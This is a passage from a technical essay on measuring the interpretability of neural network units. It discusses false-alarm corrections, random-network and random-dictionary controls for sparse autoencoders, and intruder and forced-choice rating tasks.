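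Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the results of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. An earlier validation study had found one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for false positives and missed infections lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the small number of uninfected people in the validation study. The false-alarm rate matters most when few positives are real, so a study that expects to find few meaningful units needs an especially large control.

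The formula gives a negative estimated share, which is impossible, if the observed rate is lower than f. This can happen by chance or because f was measured with raters or material that do not match the study. If s and f are equal, the formula divides by zero. Raters then say yes equally often to both kinds of unit, so their answers provide no information about the true share.

Edwards and colleagues stress that the error rates have to carry over to the main study. This is a reason to mix the random sets in with the real ones when collecting ratings. The experiments with noise showed that people say yes less often when they expect fewer real targets, so raters who know they are looking at a batch of controls may have a lower false-alarm rate than in the main study.

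### Hit rates and the objects in synthetic images

To measure a hit rate, researchers need units they already know are meaningful. The output units of an image classifier qualify, because training assigns each one to a category. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of both output and hidden units in AlexNet, an influential image classifier with 1,000 output categories. They did so for a different purpose, to find out whether its units respond to particular kinds of object.

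For each unit, the researchers used a second network to generate 100 realistic-looking images that strongly activate it, and arranged them in a grid. Paid volunteers said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. Before starting, they saw example grids whose images shared only a colour, shape or texture, for which the right answer was no. Five or six people judged each of the 3,299 grids.

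| Layer | "Yes" answers | Grids to which at least 80% of raters said yes | Of these, share whose label matched the unit's most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer (hidden) | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34% |
| First fully connected layer (hidden) | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95% |

The output layer suggests a hit rate of about 0.71 for these volunteers and images. The study had no control grids, such as images generated without a target unit, so it did not directly measure the false-alarm rate. But if raters are more likely to say yes to a meaningful unit than to a meaningless one, the false-alarm rate cannot be higher than the observed rate, which was about 21% in the hidden layers. The share of hidden units that respond to an object would then range from zero, if the false-alarm rate is 21%, to about 30% (0.21 / 0.71), if there are no false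 alarms. The 30% figure also assumes that an object is as easy to recognise in the images for a hidden unit as in those for an output unit, which may well be wrong.

If five volunteers each said yes to a random 21% of the grids, at least four of them would agree on a yes for only 0.8% of grids. The actual figures for the hidden layers were 3.1% and 4.3%, so a few of these grids did contain something that most people could see. But at least 80% of the yes answers in the hidden layers went to grids where fewer than four volunteers said yes. Some of those answers may be false alarms, and others may come from people who spotted an object that the rest missed.

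Even when the volunteers agreed, they often described the images correctly without identifying what the unit responded to. All of them saw dogs in the images for one hidden unit. The photograph that activated the unit most was of a retriever, but a measure that compares average activations across categories ranked computer monitors first.

Top-activating photographs can mislead in a similar way. Of the 60 photographs that most strongly activated another hidden unit, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so any rater would have called it a butterfly detector. Yet those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset. Gale and colleagues also found the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, and over 99% of the photographs above it showed something other than a Monarch. Monarchs were so rare, at about one photograph in 580, that even a fairly good detector would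 pick up many more photographs of other things. But the other Monarchs were spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. A random-examples control would not have revealed this, because the raters would have been right about the photographs they saw.

### Comparing two groups of units

Researchers often want to know whether one model or method has more interpretable units than another. If both groups have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, the difference between their observed rates is

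observed difference = (s − f) × (t₁ − t₂)

Since s − f is less than one, the observed difference is smaller than the true one. Suppose 60% of the units in one model and 20% of those in another have a meaning. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.14, raters will say yes to about 60% and 29%, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 30. With f = 0.30, the rates will be 66% and 42%, a gap of 24 points. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for judging bias in studies of workplace hazards, likewise notes that equal error rates can make a single percentage too high or too low but nearly always shrink the difference between two groups. A comparison can therefore be informative even if nobody knows the exact false-alarm rate.

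This protection disappears when the false-alarm rates differ. If 20% of the units in both models have a meaning, but the false-alarm rate is 0.14 for the first model and 0.30 for the second, raters will say yes to 29% of units in the first and 42% in the second, a gap of 13 points even though the models are equally interpretable.

False-alarm rates could differ between groups because one group's examples come from a dataset with fewer topics, because they are longer and so more likely to contain coincidences, or because raters can tell which method the researchers hope will do better. The rates also depend on how difficult the items are. In *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), a study of faults in industrial machines, human reviewers had a false-positive rate of 58% on a set of especially hard cases. The study assumed a rate of 5% to 10% for clear-cut recordings and corrected each group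 separately.

Such differences can change which model comes out ahead. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that a forced-choice task had different baselines for two image networks, and that accounting for this reversed the networks' order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that the Rogan-Gladen correction can itself reverse the order of two models if researchers measure a language-model grader's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for the other's. The resulting bias is larger when s − f is small, because the formula divides by it. Each group of units therefore needs its own random examples, unless researchers can show that the groups have the same false-alarm rate.

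### Which false-alarm rate to use

Random examples show how raters respond to sentences that no unit selected, but not how they respond to the top sentences for a direction without any special meaning. Those top sentences may come from the same cluster and have a good deal in common. In the BERT study, the choice of control greatly changes the estimated share of neurons that have a meaning. If the hit rate is 0.9 and the false-alarm rate is the 14% from random sentences, the observed 80% for neurons implies that 87% of them have a meaning. If the false-alarm rate is instead the 82% from random directions, the estimate falls below zero.

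The first calculation supports the claim that the top sentences for most neurons share something that random sentences do not. The second gives no reason to think that neurons are more meaningful than other directions. Neither calculation shows whether BERT learned the patterns in training, because a random direction in a trained network still sorts sentences using what the network has learned.

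## Random directions, random weights and random dictionaries

Showing raters random sentences removes the network from the experiment. Other controls keep most of the experiment and randomise one part of it, and which part they randomise determines which conclusion they can undermine.

| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys | Conclusion it can undermine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The trained network and the data | The choice of particular directions | Neurons or SAE features mean more than other directions |
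| Random weights | The network's design, the data and the method of analysis | Everything the network learned | The meaning is a result of training |
| Noise inputs | The trained network | The fixed vector for each word | The scoring method gives high scores only when there is a pattern |
| Random dictionary | The trained network and its activations | Some or all of what the SAE learned | The SAE has found the network's own features |
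| Random explanations | The units and the scoring method | The match between a unit and its explanation | A high score means that the explanation fits |

A unit can pass one control and fail another. Raters saw patterns much more often for BERT's neurons than for random sentences, but no more often than for random directions, where both raters saw a pattern 82% of the time. A feature that is active only on the word "papers" would easily pass the random-sentence control, because random sentences rarely share such a word. But SAEs also find features like this in networks with random weights, so finding one would not be evidence that the network had learned anything.

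A unit that fails a control can still be meaningful. The feature for "papers" responds to that word whether or not training caused it to.

### Random directions in image networks

The dispute about random directions is older than SAEs. By 2013, researchers were already interpreting the units of image networks by looking at the images that activated them most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues also looked at the top images for random directions, both in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet.

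The top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents, and that the meaning probably lies in the space of activations as a whole.

Their evidence was a few rows of captioned images. They did not collect ratings or show rows of random images for comparison. Many other captions were also possible. One row for a random direction consists entirely of 2s, and its caption describes the direction as sensitive to a "lower left loop", although "the digit 2" would have fitted just as well. The dataset contains only ten digits, so images that a network treats as similar will usually show the same digit and are almost certain to share some stroke.

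Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with an automatic measurement. They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, in most cases pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images, and highlighted those positions. They then compared the highlighted regions with the labelled regions for every concept:

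IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its intersection over union (IoU) was above 0.04. This is a lenient standard, because highlighted and labelled regions of equal size need to share only about 8% of their area to meet it.

Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places and multiplied their activation vector by a random rotation matrix Q. This produces 256 new directions at right angles to one another, each a random mixture of the old units. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose of Q in the next step would undo it and leave the network's output unchanged. But the rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original. Smaller rotations reduced the number less.

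In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects, and the number of concepts fell in both. They also retrained the later layers of a network on top of a rotated layer. The retrained network classified 51.7% of images correctly, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. A layer can become much less interpretable, by this measure, while remaining about as useful for classification.

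Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts, so five directions that all matched "sky" would count once. Some of the 80% drop may therefore come from such repeats rather than from directions that matched nothing.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results probably differ mainly because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, while Bau and colleagues used the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues searched the rotated directions for the best detector of heads, and its top images seemed highly consistent. Over the whole dataset, however, it matched heads less well than the best single unit did. The top images for a random direction can come from one cluster of similar pictures, as the top sentences did in BERT, even if the direction doesn't track that kind of picture in general.

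The studies also differed in what counted as a meaning. Szegedy and colleagues could look at a row of pictures and choose any description that fitted, while Bau and colleagues had to use a list of concepts drawn up in advance. A fixed list prevents people from fitting a description to the pictures afterwards, but some rotated directions may have responded to a recognisable concept that was not on the list.

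Human raters provide a partial check on the automatic labels. For interpretable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. These ratings covered only the original units, so they do not measure how many of the rotated directions people would have found interpretable.

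The two findings are compatible, because random directions can have coherent top images even if single units match concepts better over the whole range of activations. Raters in the BERT experiment saw only the top ten sentences, so the experiment could have missed such an advantage.

The advantage may also have been smaller in BERT. AlexNet applies a nonlinear function to each unit in this layer separately, which gives single units a special role in its calculations. The BERT vectors come from a point in the network where no such function acts on individual entries.

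The patterns people report for random directions are real regularities in the data, which the network may have learned to represent. But a clear pattern doesn't show that a direction is special, because many other directions would have produced an equally clear one.

### Networks with random weights

A random direction in a trained network still benefits from training. To find out what training contributed, researchers need a network without it.

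Bricken and colleagues fitted an SAE to their one-layer language model after shuffling its weights. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code or LaTeX. The researchers could make little sense of any features except the single-token ones. They concluded that training had given the model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would have.

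The researchers knew that the weights were random when they inspected the features, and they reported no counts. Someone who expects nonsense may give up on a difficult feature sooner. They published the features, which helps readers check for themselves, but readers also know which model the features come from. A less demanding rater might have seen several pieces of LaTeX, labelled the feature "LaTeX" and judged it interpretable.

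It makes sense that a random network still has single-token features. A language model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Random weights scramble the embedding, but in the same way each time, so the word "papers" produces similar activations wherever it appears.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, make this argument more general. Suppose that an activation vector x is a sum of a few properties of the text, plus noise:

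x = Dz + noise

Here z is a long list of numbers, most of them zero, that records which properties are present, and each column of D is the direction for one property. If the network multiplies x by any matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions change from D to WD, but the sparse list z stays the same, so an SAE could still recover it. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can even make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine how much each of these effects explains what happens in a full language model.

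### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with Pythia, a family of open language models. They used sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and fitted SAEs to the activations of five versions of the models:

- the trained model;
- a model in which random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix;
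- a model that keeps the trained embeddings but has random weights everywhere else;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with noise as its input, so that each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs.

The scores in this experiment came from a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, not from people. It wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE. Then, in a test called fuzzing, it received texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that the language model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect explanation gives 1.

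In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The version with noise inputs scored close to 0.5, which shows that the scoring method does not produce high scores for everything. The explanations of features in the random models must therefore have contained real information about when those features were active.

The random versions of the smaller models scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. This may help explain why Bricken and colleagues saw a clear difference in their one-layer model. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores for that model also separated the trained version from the shuffled one.

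The average scores hid a difference in what the features were about. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. If a feature is active only on "papers", H is zero. If its activation is spread equally over eight tokens, H is 3 with logarithms to base 2. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

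The example features from random versions of the largest model were active on "papers", "trainers", "small" or "tasks". In these versions, features that were active on a wider range of tokens tended to score worse. The trained model also had features that were active on many different tokens and still scored well.

People would probably also call many of the single-token features interpretable. Elhage and colleagues gave the word "apple" as an example of a rule that would make a neuron interpretable. A human interpretability rate could therefore also be high in a random network, although we can't infer how high from these automated scores. Reporting separate rates for single-token features and all others would make the comparison with a random network much more informative.

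### How much the scoring method explains

One reply to Heap and colleagues is that the test was too easy for features of this kind. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which introduced fuzzing, warns that an explanation can score well if it names the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature. One feature in that study had a fuzzing score of 0.9. Its explanation mentioned verbs that link a subject to further information, so the language model recognised marked words such as "is". In another test, detection, the model had to predict whether a whole text would activate the feature, with no words marked. The score fell to 0.43 because the explanation was too vague about the context.

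Another weakness is that researchers usually choose the texts that don't activate the feature at random, and a random text is unlikely to contain any particular word. If the explanation is "the word papers", the language model can pass by looking for that word. The test hardly ever includes a text that contains "papers" but doesn't activate the feature, so it can't distinguish a feature for any use of the word from one for academic papers only. Some of what training adds to a network would then have no effect on the score.

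This reply explains part of the result but probably not all of it. Heap and colleagues also used detection and again found similar scores for trained and random models. But detection has the same problem with randomly chosen texts, so the two tests are not independent. A stricter test would include texts in which the right word appears in the wrong context.

The language model's mistakes could also have lowered the scores for random networks. One feature in a random model was active on "Stark" in its top three examples, which contained "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model explained the feature as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". People are also prone to this kind of overinterpretation, but a person who saw these examples would probably have written "Stark".

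*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* compared automated scores with human judgements of how well explanations fitted particular texts. Across 81 explanations, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. Language models and people thus agree reasonably well about which explanations fit, but they might not find the same difference, or lack of one, between trained and random networks.

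The kind of data may also matter. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess-playing networks, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Words already correspond to many of the concepts people care about, so even a network that does little more than pass them along will have features that are easy to name. A fork or a threat in chess is much harder to identify from the position of a single piece, so a network has to combine information about several pieces to represent one.

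### Random dictionaries

An SAE's dictionary is the set of directions it learns. An SAE could have a high interpretability rate because its dictionary captures how the network represents things, or merely because almost any large dictionary fitted to a trained network would have a high rate. To distinguish these explanations, researchers keep the trained network unchanged and randomise parts of the SAE.

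Each SAE feature has two directions. The encoder direction (w in the earlier formula) determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction (d) is what it then adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- Frozen Decoder: the decoder directions are random and never change, while the SAE learns everything else.
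- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which means that it can turn by no more than 37 degrees.
- Frozen Encoder: the encoder directions are random and never change, while the SAE learns the decoder directions and the thresholds at which features become active.

They fitted these SAEs to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, two open language models. To score interpretability, they chose 200 random features per SAE, leaving out those that were almost never active. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each feature from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly. It then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the feature. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

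For one common type of SAE, the Soft-Frozen version averaged 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract) and the ordinary version 0.90. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. These scores come from a single run, so the 0.02 difference is weak evidence that the ordinary version is better. A language model produced all the scores.

In the Soft-Frozen version, the encoder is trained without restriction, and it determines which texts activate a feature. A rater who looked at the top-activating texts would therefore be judging what the encoder learned, so the result does not show that random features are as interpretable as learned ones.

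The decoder directions are not entirely random either. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, even with 73,728 random directions to choose from, the chance that any of them has a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with a given feature of the network is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They take this as evidence that the SAE does well without finding meaningful directions. But consider a starting direction r and a feature u at right angles to it. The SAE can move its decoder direction to

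d = 0.8r + 0.6u

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with u. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. The rule therefore allows a decoder direction to point much closer to a feature than it would by chance.

Of the three, the Frozen Encoder is closest to the random directions in the BERT study, because random numbers set the direction that determines which texts activate a feature most strongly. Its lower scores suggest that learning makes features easier to describe. Still, guessing would almost never get more than 70 out of 100 texts right, so chance does not explain the 30% of features that score above 0.7. Some random directions in a trained language model respond to things that a short description can capture, as some do in image networks.

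Korznikov and colleagues also read examples for some features themselves and found abstract themes, such as measurements and quantities, or words expressing kindness. But they concentrated on the features with the highest scores. Among 200 features, the best few would look coherent even if most had no clear theme, so their reading shows that such features exist in restricted SAEs but not how common they are.

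In a separate check, they compared features from SAEs for CLIP, a network that relates images to text, with features from SAEs with random weights. They viewed images at several levels of activation. Some of the trained features in two of the four layers were clearer, but many in the other two were ambiguous. This comparison does rely on human judgment, but it gives no interpretability rates.

### A completely random SAE

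*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* included a stricter version of this control, an untrained SAE. It also paired real features with random explanations to measure how well an unrelated explanation would score. Language models again gave the scores, this time using examples from the whole range of activations.

| What the language model scored | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
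|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Random explanations scored almost exactly at chance, as expected. The SAE with random weights did only slightly better, and three quarters of its features had fuzzing scores of 0.60 or less. By this measure, the trained SAE had learned something that random directions lack.

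This seems to contradict the BERT study, in which people found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. But raters in that study saw only the top ten sentences, while these explanations had to work for weak activations as well as strong ones. Szegedy and colleagues and Bau and colleagues differ in much the same way. The contrast suggests that a random direction often has a clear theme in its strongest activations but not in its weaker ones, though the studies differ in too many other ways to settle the point. An experiment could test this by showing the same human raters strongly and weakly activating examples for the same random directions.

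The random SAE's features also scored lower than trained features in a test of how features affect a model's output, which bears on whether the network uses them. Researchers increased a feature's activation while the model was writing and measured how much the resulting text helped a language model predict the feature's explanation. The gap was larger when the intervention was strong.

A low score for random dictionaries still would not prove that a trained SAE has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether four types of SAE could recover known features from artificial data. They built activation vectors with 100 entries out of 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to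 9% of the true features, nearly all from among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered almost every one, while the others still found almost none. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features, although the data left out the correlations between features that real text would produce, and nobody rated the results.

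### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalizes from findings like these, defining a dead salmon as a case in which researchers run a complete analysis on a system they know lacks the mechanism they are looking for and still get a positive result.

The paper's example uses a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the token vectors for each sentence. Several components of the averaged vectors correlated with whether the review was positive or negative (p < 0.05). They deliberately did not correct for the number of components they tested, and they do not expect these weak correlations to survive a correction. But a simple classifier could also predict the sentiment better than chance from the network's activations. Correcting for multiple tests would not necessarily remove this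 result, because a random network still passes on some information about the words.

The paper therefore recommends comparing a finding with what the same method produces in random networks, not only with chance. The null hypothesis is that a network with the same design but random weights would give an equally strong result. When the researchers applied such a test to classifiers of this kind, some apparent discoveries disappeared and many effects became much smaller.

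A simple version of the test would work for interpretability rates. Researchers make R random networks, apply the same method to each and count the number k whose interpretability rate is at least as high as that of the trained network. The p-value is then

p = (k + 1) / (R + 1)

If 19 random networks all have a lower rate than the trained one, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Judging 50 units in each of the 20 networks, at a minute and a half per unit, would take human raters 25 hours, even with only one rater per unit. Using a single random network would take much less time and could show that its units differ from those of the trained network, but not how much the rate varies between random networks.

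Researchers can also randomise only part of the network. *The Dead Salmons* suggests resetting individual blocks of layers, rotating the activations, or using a partly trained network. For example, if a feature for "legal language" still appears when everything except the embeddings is random, the later layers did not have to learn anything to produce it. If it disappears when researchers reset one block, the network may form the feature in that block, although the reset could also have disrupted something the feature depends on.

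The comparison with a salmon is imperfect because a random network does respond to words, unlike a dead fish shown photographs. A feature for "papers" in such a network is a correct finding about that network, and it becomes a false discovery only if someone presents it as a result of training.

*The Dead Salmons* itself calls passing this kind of test a low bar. Even if a trained network has more interpretable units than any random one, the explanation of a particular unit may still be wrong. Several incompatible explanations might fit the same activations equally well, and a comparison with a random network would not show which one, if any, is right.

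## Rating tasks with a right answer

When a rater imagines a pattern and says yes, the interpretability rate goes up, and the researcher cannot tell this yes from a justified one. A random-examples control estimates how often raters make this mistake but doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking a question whose answer they know from the recorded activations, such as which of five texts does not activate the unit.

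Suppose the texts that activate a unit are no different from random ones. The rater looks at five texts, decides that four are about relationships, and picks the fifth as the one that doesn't activate the unit. Any of the five was equally likely to be that one, so the rater is right one time in five. Being more imaginative or wanting to please the experimenter wouldn't improve those odds. The imagined pattern usually leads to a wrong answer here, whereas in a yes-or-no task it would have counted in the unit's favour.

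Researchers therefore know in advance what guessing would score. If a rater recognises the right answer on a share k of the screens and guesses among m options on the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/m

k = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1/m. In a yes-or-no study, researchers have to estimate the false-alarm rate from a control that may be too small, but here the task design sets it.

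| Task | What the rater has to do | Expected score if there is nothing to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Word intruder | Find the word that does not belong among six | 17% correct |
| Text intruder | Find the text that does not activate the unit among five | 20% correct |
| Forced choice | Pick the more strongly activating of two images | 50% correct |
| Labelling from a description | Select the images that fit a description | A correlation of 0 with the unit's activations |
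| Line-up | Find the real display among m | 1/m correct |

### Intruder tasks

The intruder task comes from research on topic models, which describe each topic in a collection of documents by the probability of each word. People usually judged a topic by reading its most probable words and deciding whether they made sense together, much as raters judge neurons. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) replaced this impression with a test. According to Mayhew's (2013) lecture slides, also titled *Reading Tea Leaves*, researchers take a topic's five most probable words, add a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, shuffle the six, and ask a crowd worker to find the intruder.

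Most people would pick "senator" as the intruder in "goal, league, senator, striker, referee, penalty". If the other five words had nothing in common, people would have no good reason to pick one word over another. The intruder has to be a common word in some other topic, because otherwise people could spot it by its rarity without understanding the topic.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model and found that models better at predicting unseen documents could have less meaningful topics. A statistical measure of fit would therefore have been a poor substitute for the human answers.

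Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted the task to SAE features. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if they can't put the difference into words. Each screen showed five texts of 32 tokens. Four activated the feature about equally strongly, because they came from the same tenth of its activation distribution. The fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. Highlighting marked the active tokens in the four texts and a similar number of randomly chosen tokens in the intruder.

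Paulo and Belrose did the rating themselves, judging 105 features from four SAEs for the small language model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder on 64% of screens on average, and on 78% when the texts came from the strongest activations. By the formula above, a rater would score 64% by recognising the intruder on 55% of screens and guessing on the rest. The average was nearly the same, 65%, in the paper's 2025 preprint, which covered 56 features.

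One third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The second figure is not an exact share of features without meaning, because each score comes from only 10 to 20 screens on average. Someone who guesses on ten screens will get at least three right about 32% of the time, so a feature without any pattern could easily score 30% or more. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the high scores, since guessing gives eight or more right answers out of ten only about once in 13,000 attempts.

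The 20% baseline also assumes that only the feature's own pattern sets the intruder apart, but the highlighting may have done so too. Some features are active on several neighbouring tokens, whereas randomly chosen tokens are usually scattered across the text. A rater could learn to pick the text with scattered highlights without understanding what the feature responds to. Researchers could test for this by copying the highlight positions from real screens onto random texts and checking whether raters still beat 20%.

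Practice is another possible problem, because a rater who sees many screens for one feature may gradually learn to recognise it. Paulo and Belrose mixed screens for different features to reduce this effect.

Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest, but it stayed well above chance throughout the range. The same task can be used to test whether strong and weak activations look different. In one version, all five texts activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly. When the intruder came from the weakest tenth and the other four texts came from the strongest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. If each feature had a single meaning that was either present or absent, the score should have been close to the chance rate of 20%. For many features, the top examples are therefore not representative of the rest.

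### Forced choice between two images

In a forced choice between two options, the rater's threshold for saying yes no longer matters. The rater gets some amount of evidence from each option and picks the one with more. The difference between the two amounts has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

probability of a right answer = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula contains no threshold, so the three observers with d′ = 1 whose different expectations gave them false-alarm rates from under 1% to 81% would all be right 76% of the time.

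*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image networks using a forced-choice task adapted from experiments by Borowski and colleagues in 2020 and by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues in 2021. (This is a different Zimmermann from the one who studied faces in noise.)

Each participant saw two sets of nine reference images. The set on one side of the screen strongly activated a unit, and the set on the other side came from the opposite end of the unit's activation range. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the range. The participant picked the photograph that went with the strongly activating images, rated their confidence from one to three, and then learned whether the choice was right. Participants did not have to name what the images had in common. In one condition the reference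 images were photographs, and in another they were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly or as weakly as possible.

The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people for each unit. Participants were crowd workers with a good record on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They did at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five catch trials that had obvious answers. The researchers discarded a worker's data if the worker

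- needed more than three attempts at the practice trials;
- spent less than 15 seconds reading the instructions;
- got fewer than four of the five catch trials right;
- took less than 135 seconds or more than 2,500 seconds in total;
- chose the same position on the screen in more than 90% of trials;
- had already taken part.

Only 76,000 of about 133,000 responses passed these checks. The checks don't depend on accuracy in the real trials, so they don't push the scores up by selecting people who gave right answers about the units. Someone who passes every check and then guesses will still average 50%. Because of the checks, though, the results describe attentive people.

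With photographs as reference images, participants were around 80% accurate for all nine networks. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve accuracy. No network did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the two newest designs did slightly worse. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Synthetic images helped participants less than photographs did for every network the researchers tested with both.

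An accuracy of 80% could mean that people are right 80% of the time about every unit, or that they fully understand 60% of the units and guess on the others, so it is not the percentage of units that are interpretable. The scores for single units can help distinguish these cases, but with 30 answers each they are fairly noisy. A unit that nobody understands will get at least 20 right answers about 5% of the time, so around four out of 84 such units would appear to do better than chance.

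Because the task has right answers, the researchers could also check whether confident answers were more often right. This was true for almost all of the networks with photographs, but for two at most with synthetic images. A rubric that awards points for confidence, such as the one Bricken and colleagues used, may therefore work only for some kinds of material.

The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which one new photograph was among the most activating in the dataset and the other was among the least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two networks with less extreme photographs and the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply even when the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of activation, and it was close to chance with synthetic reference images. It fell further for photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

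Participants had probably learned what the most extreme images looked like, but little about the unit's behaviour elsewhere. They may also have relied on a very rough contrast, such as animals against buildings, which would be enough to separate the two ends of the range. The harder task would be unfair if the unit responded to something different at lower activations. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of images at the top. This makes a different response at lower activations less likely, though a smooth distribution can still contain a mixture of things.

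### Testing a description on the whole dataset

People can succeed at a forced choice without describing the unit. Researchers usually want a description, and *Beyond Top Activations* turned checking a description into a task with a right answer. Raters saw a description, such as "ground beetle", and 15 images, and selected the images that fitted it. The researchers, not the raters, then determined whether the description suited the neuron by comparing the selections with the neuron's recorded activations.

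The score is the correlation between the two over a dataset of N images:

ρ = (1/N) × Σ āᵢc̄ᵢ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and cᵢ is 1 if the description fits the image and 0 if it doesn't. The bars mean that both are standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

This score penalises descriptions that are too broad, a problem raters cannot detect from top-activating examples alone. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on questions about Johnny Cash's lyrics, which make up 1% of a dataset, and 0 on everything else. The description "Johnny Cash lyrics" has a correlation of 1 with the neuron. If 10% of the questions are about music, "music" fits every top example but has a correlation of only 0.30. A description that fits 99% of the dataset, including all of the lyrics questions, has a correlation of 0.01.

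Having people label all 50,000 images in the dataset for one description of one neuron would be expensive, at about $600. A small random sample would cost less but wouldn't work, because most descriptions fit very few images. If a description fits one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no examples.

The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which means choosing informative images more often and then giving them less weight. A network called SigLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, made a rough guess at which images fitted the description. Images with a large product of standardised activation and guessed label, ignoring its sign, had a higher chance of selection. One fifth of the sampling probability was spread evenly over the dataset, so that no image was out of reach. The estimate from n sampled images is

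ρ̂ = (1/n) × Σ (p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)) × āᵢc̄ᵢ

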